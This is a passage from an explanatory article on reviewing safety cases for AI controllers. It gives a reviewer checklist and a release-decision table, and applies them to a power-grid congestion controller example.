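The two approaches work best together. A fixed failure rate and confidence level stop the developer from choosing an easy target. The safety case must then show that the simulator, scenarios and requirement are suitable for measuring that rate. GlobalAutoRegs lists a Dutch proposal to rely more on process, using an AI management system that would avoid both product-specific AI tests and new approvals for model updates. Waymo's school-bus fault came from an update, so under such a system the developer would still need strong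 evidence that each new version behaves safely.

### A one-page review

The reviewer should have access to the logs and be free to reject the case without losing pay or future work.

1. Write out the claim, including its operating domain, disturbances, requirement, threshold and confidence level. Check that the evidence is for the software version the developer wants to release.
2. Compare the test plan's date with the dates of the results, and compare the number of runs in the logs with the number in the report.
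3. For each supporting claim, write down what has to be true for the argument to work, and find the test of it.
4. List the simulators, data and sensors that different results share.
5. Repeat 59 randomly chosen runs. If they all match the report, the reviewer can be 95% confident that at least 95% of the reported runs are accurate. Then run new scenarios that the developer has never seen.
6. Use the table to decide what to do about each problem. If more than one row applies, start with the strictest.

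| Decision | Findings that lead to it |
|---|---|
| Block release | A confirmed failure breaks an absolute requirement |
| | The evidence shows that the failure rate is above the threshold |
| | The guard or fallback fails when the controller needs it |
| | The developer can't account for missing runs, or tested a different version and can't show that the results still apply |
| Narrow the operating domain | Failures occur only in conditions that the system can reliably recognise and avoid |
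| | The simulator is accurate in only part of the domain |
| | The controller works alone but fails alongside several copies of itself |
| Require more tests | There were no failures, but too few runs to support the claim |
| | The searches missed important planted faults |
| | The developer changed the requirement after seeing the results |
| | Several results depend on one simulator |

A narrower domain needs its own tests, including tests of the handover at its new limits. During further testing, the controller can run in shadow operation or, if people have time to check its proposals, as an adviser.

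In the grid example, the controller can't be released until the developer explains the nine missing sets of runs. Even if the explanation is sound, 3,000 new simulated days are still needed because the requirement changed, and the results need support from a second simulator. The operator could try to avoid relying on the unchecked simulator by allowing the controller to act only when every line is below 60% of its limit, but a congestion controller has almost nothing to do then. Running the controller as an adviser through a winter, while engineers compare the simulator with measurements from heavily loaded lines, would be more useful.
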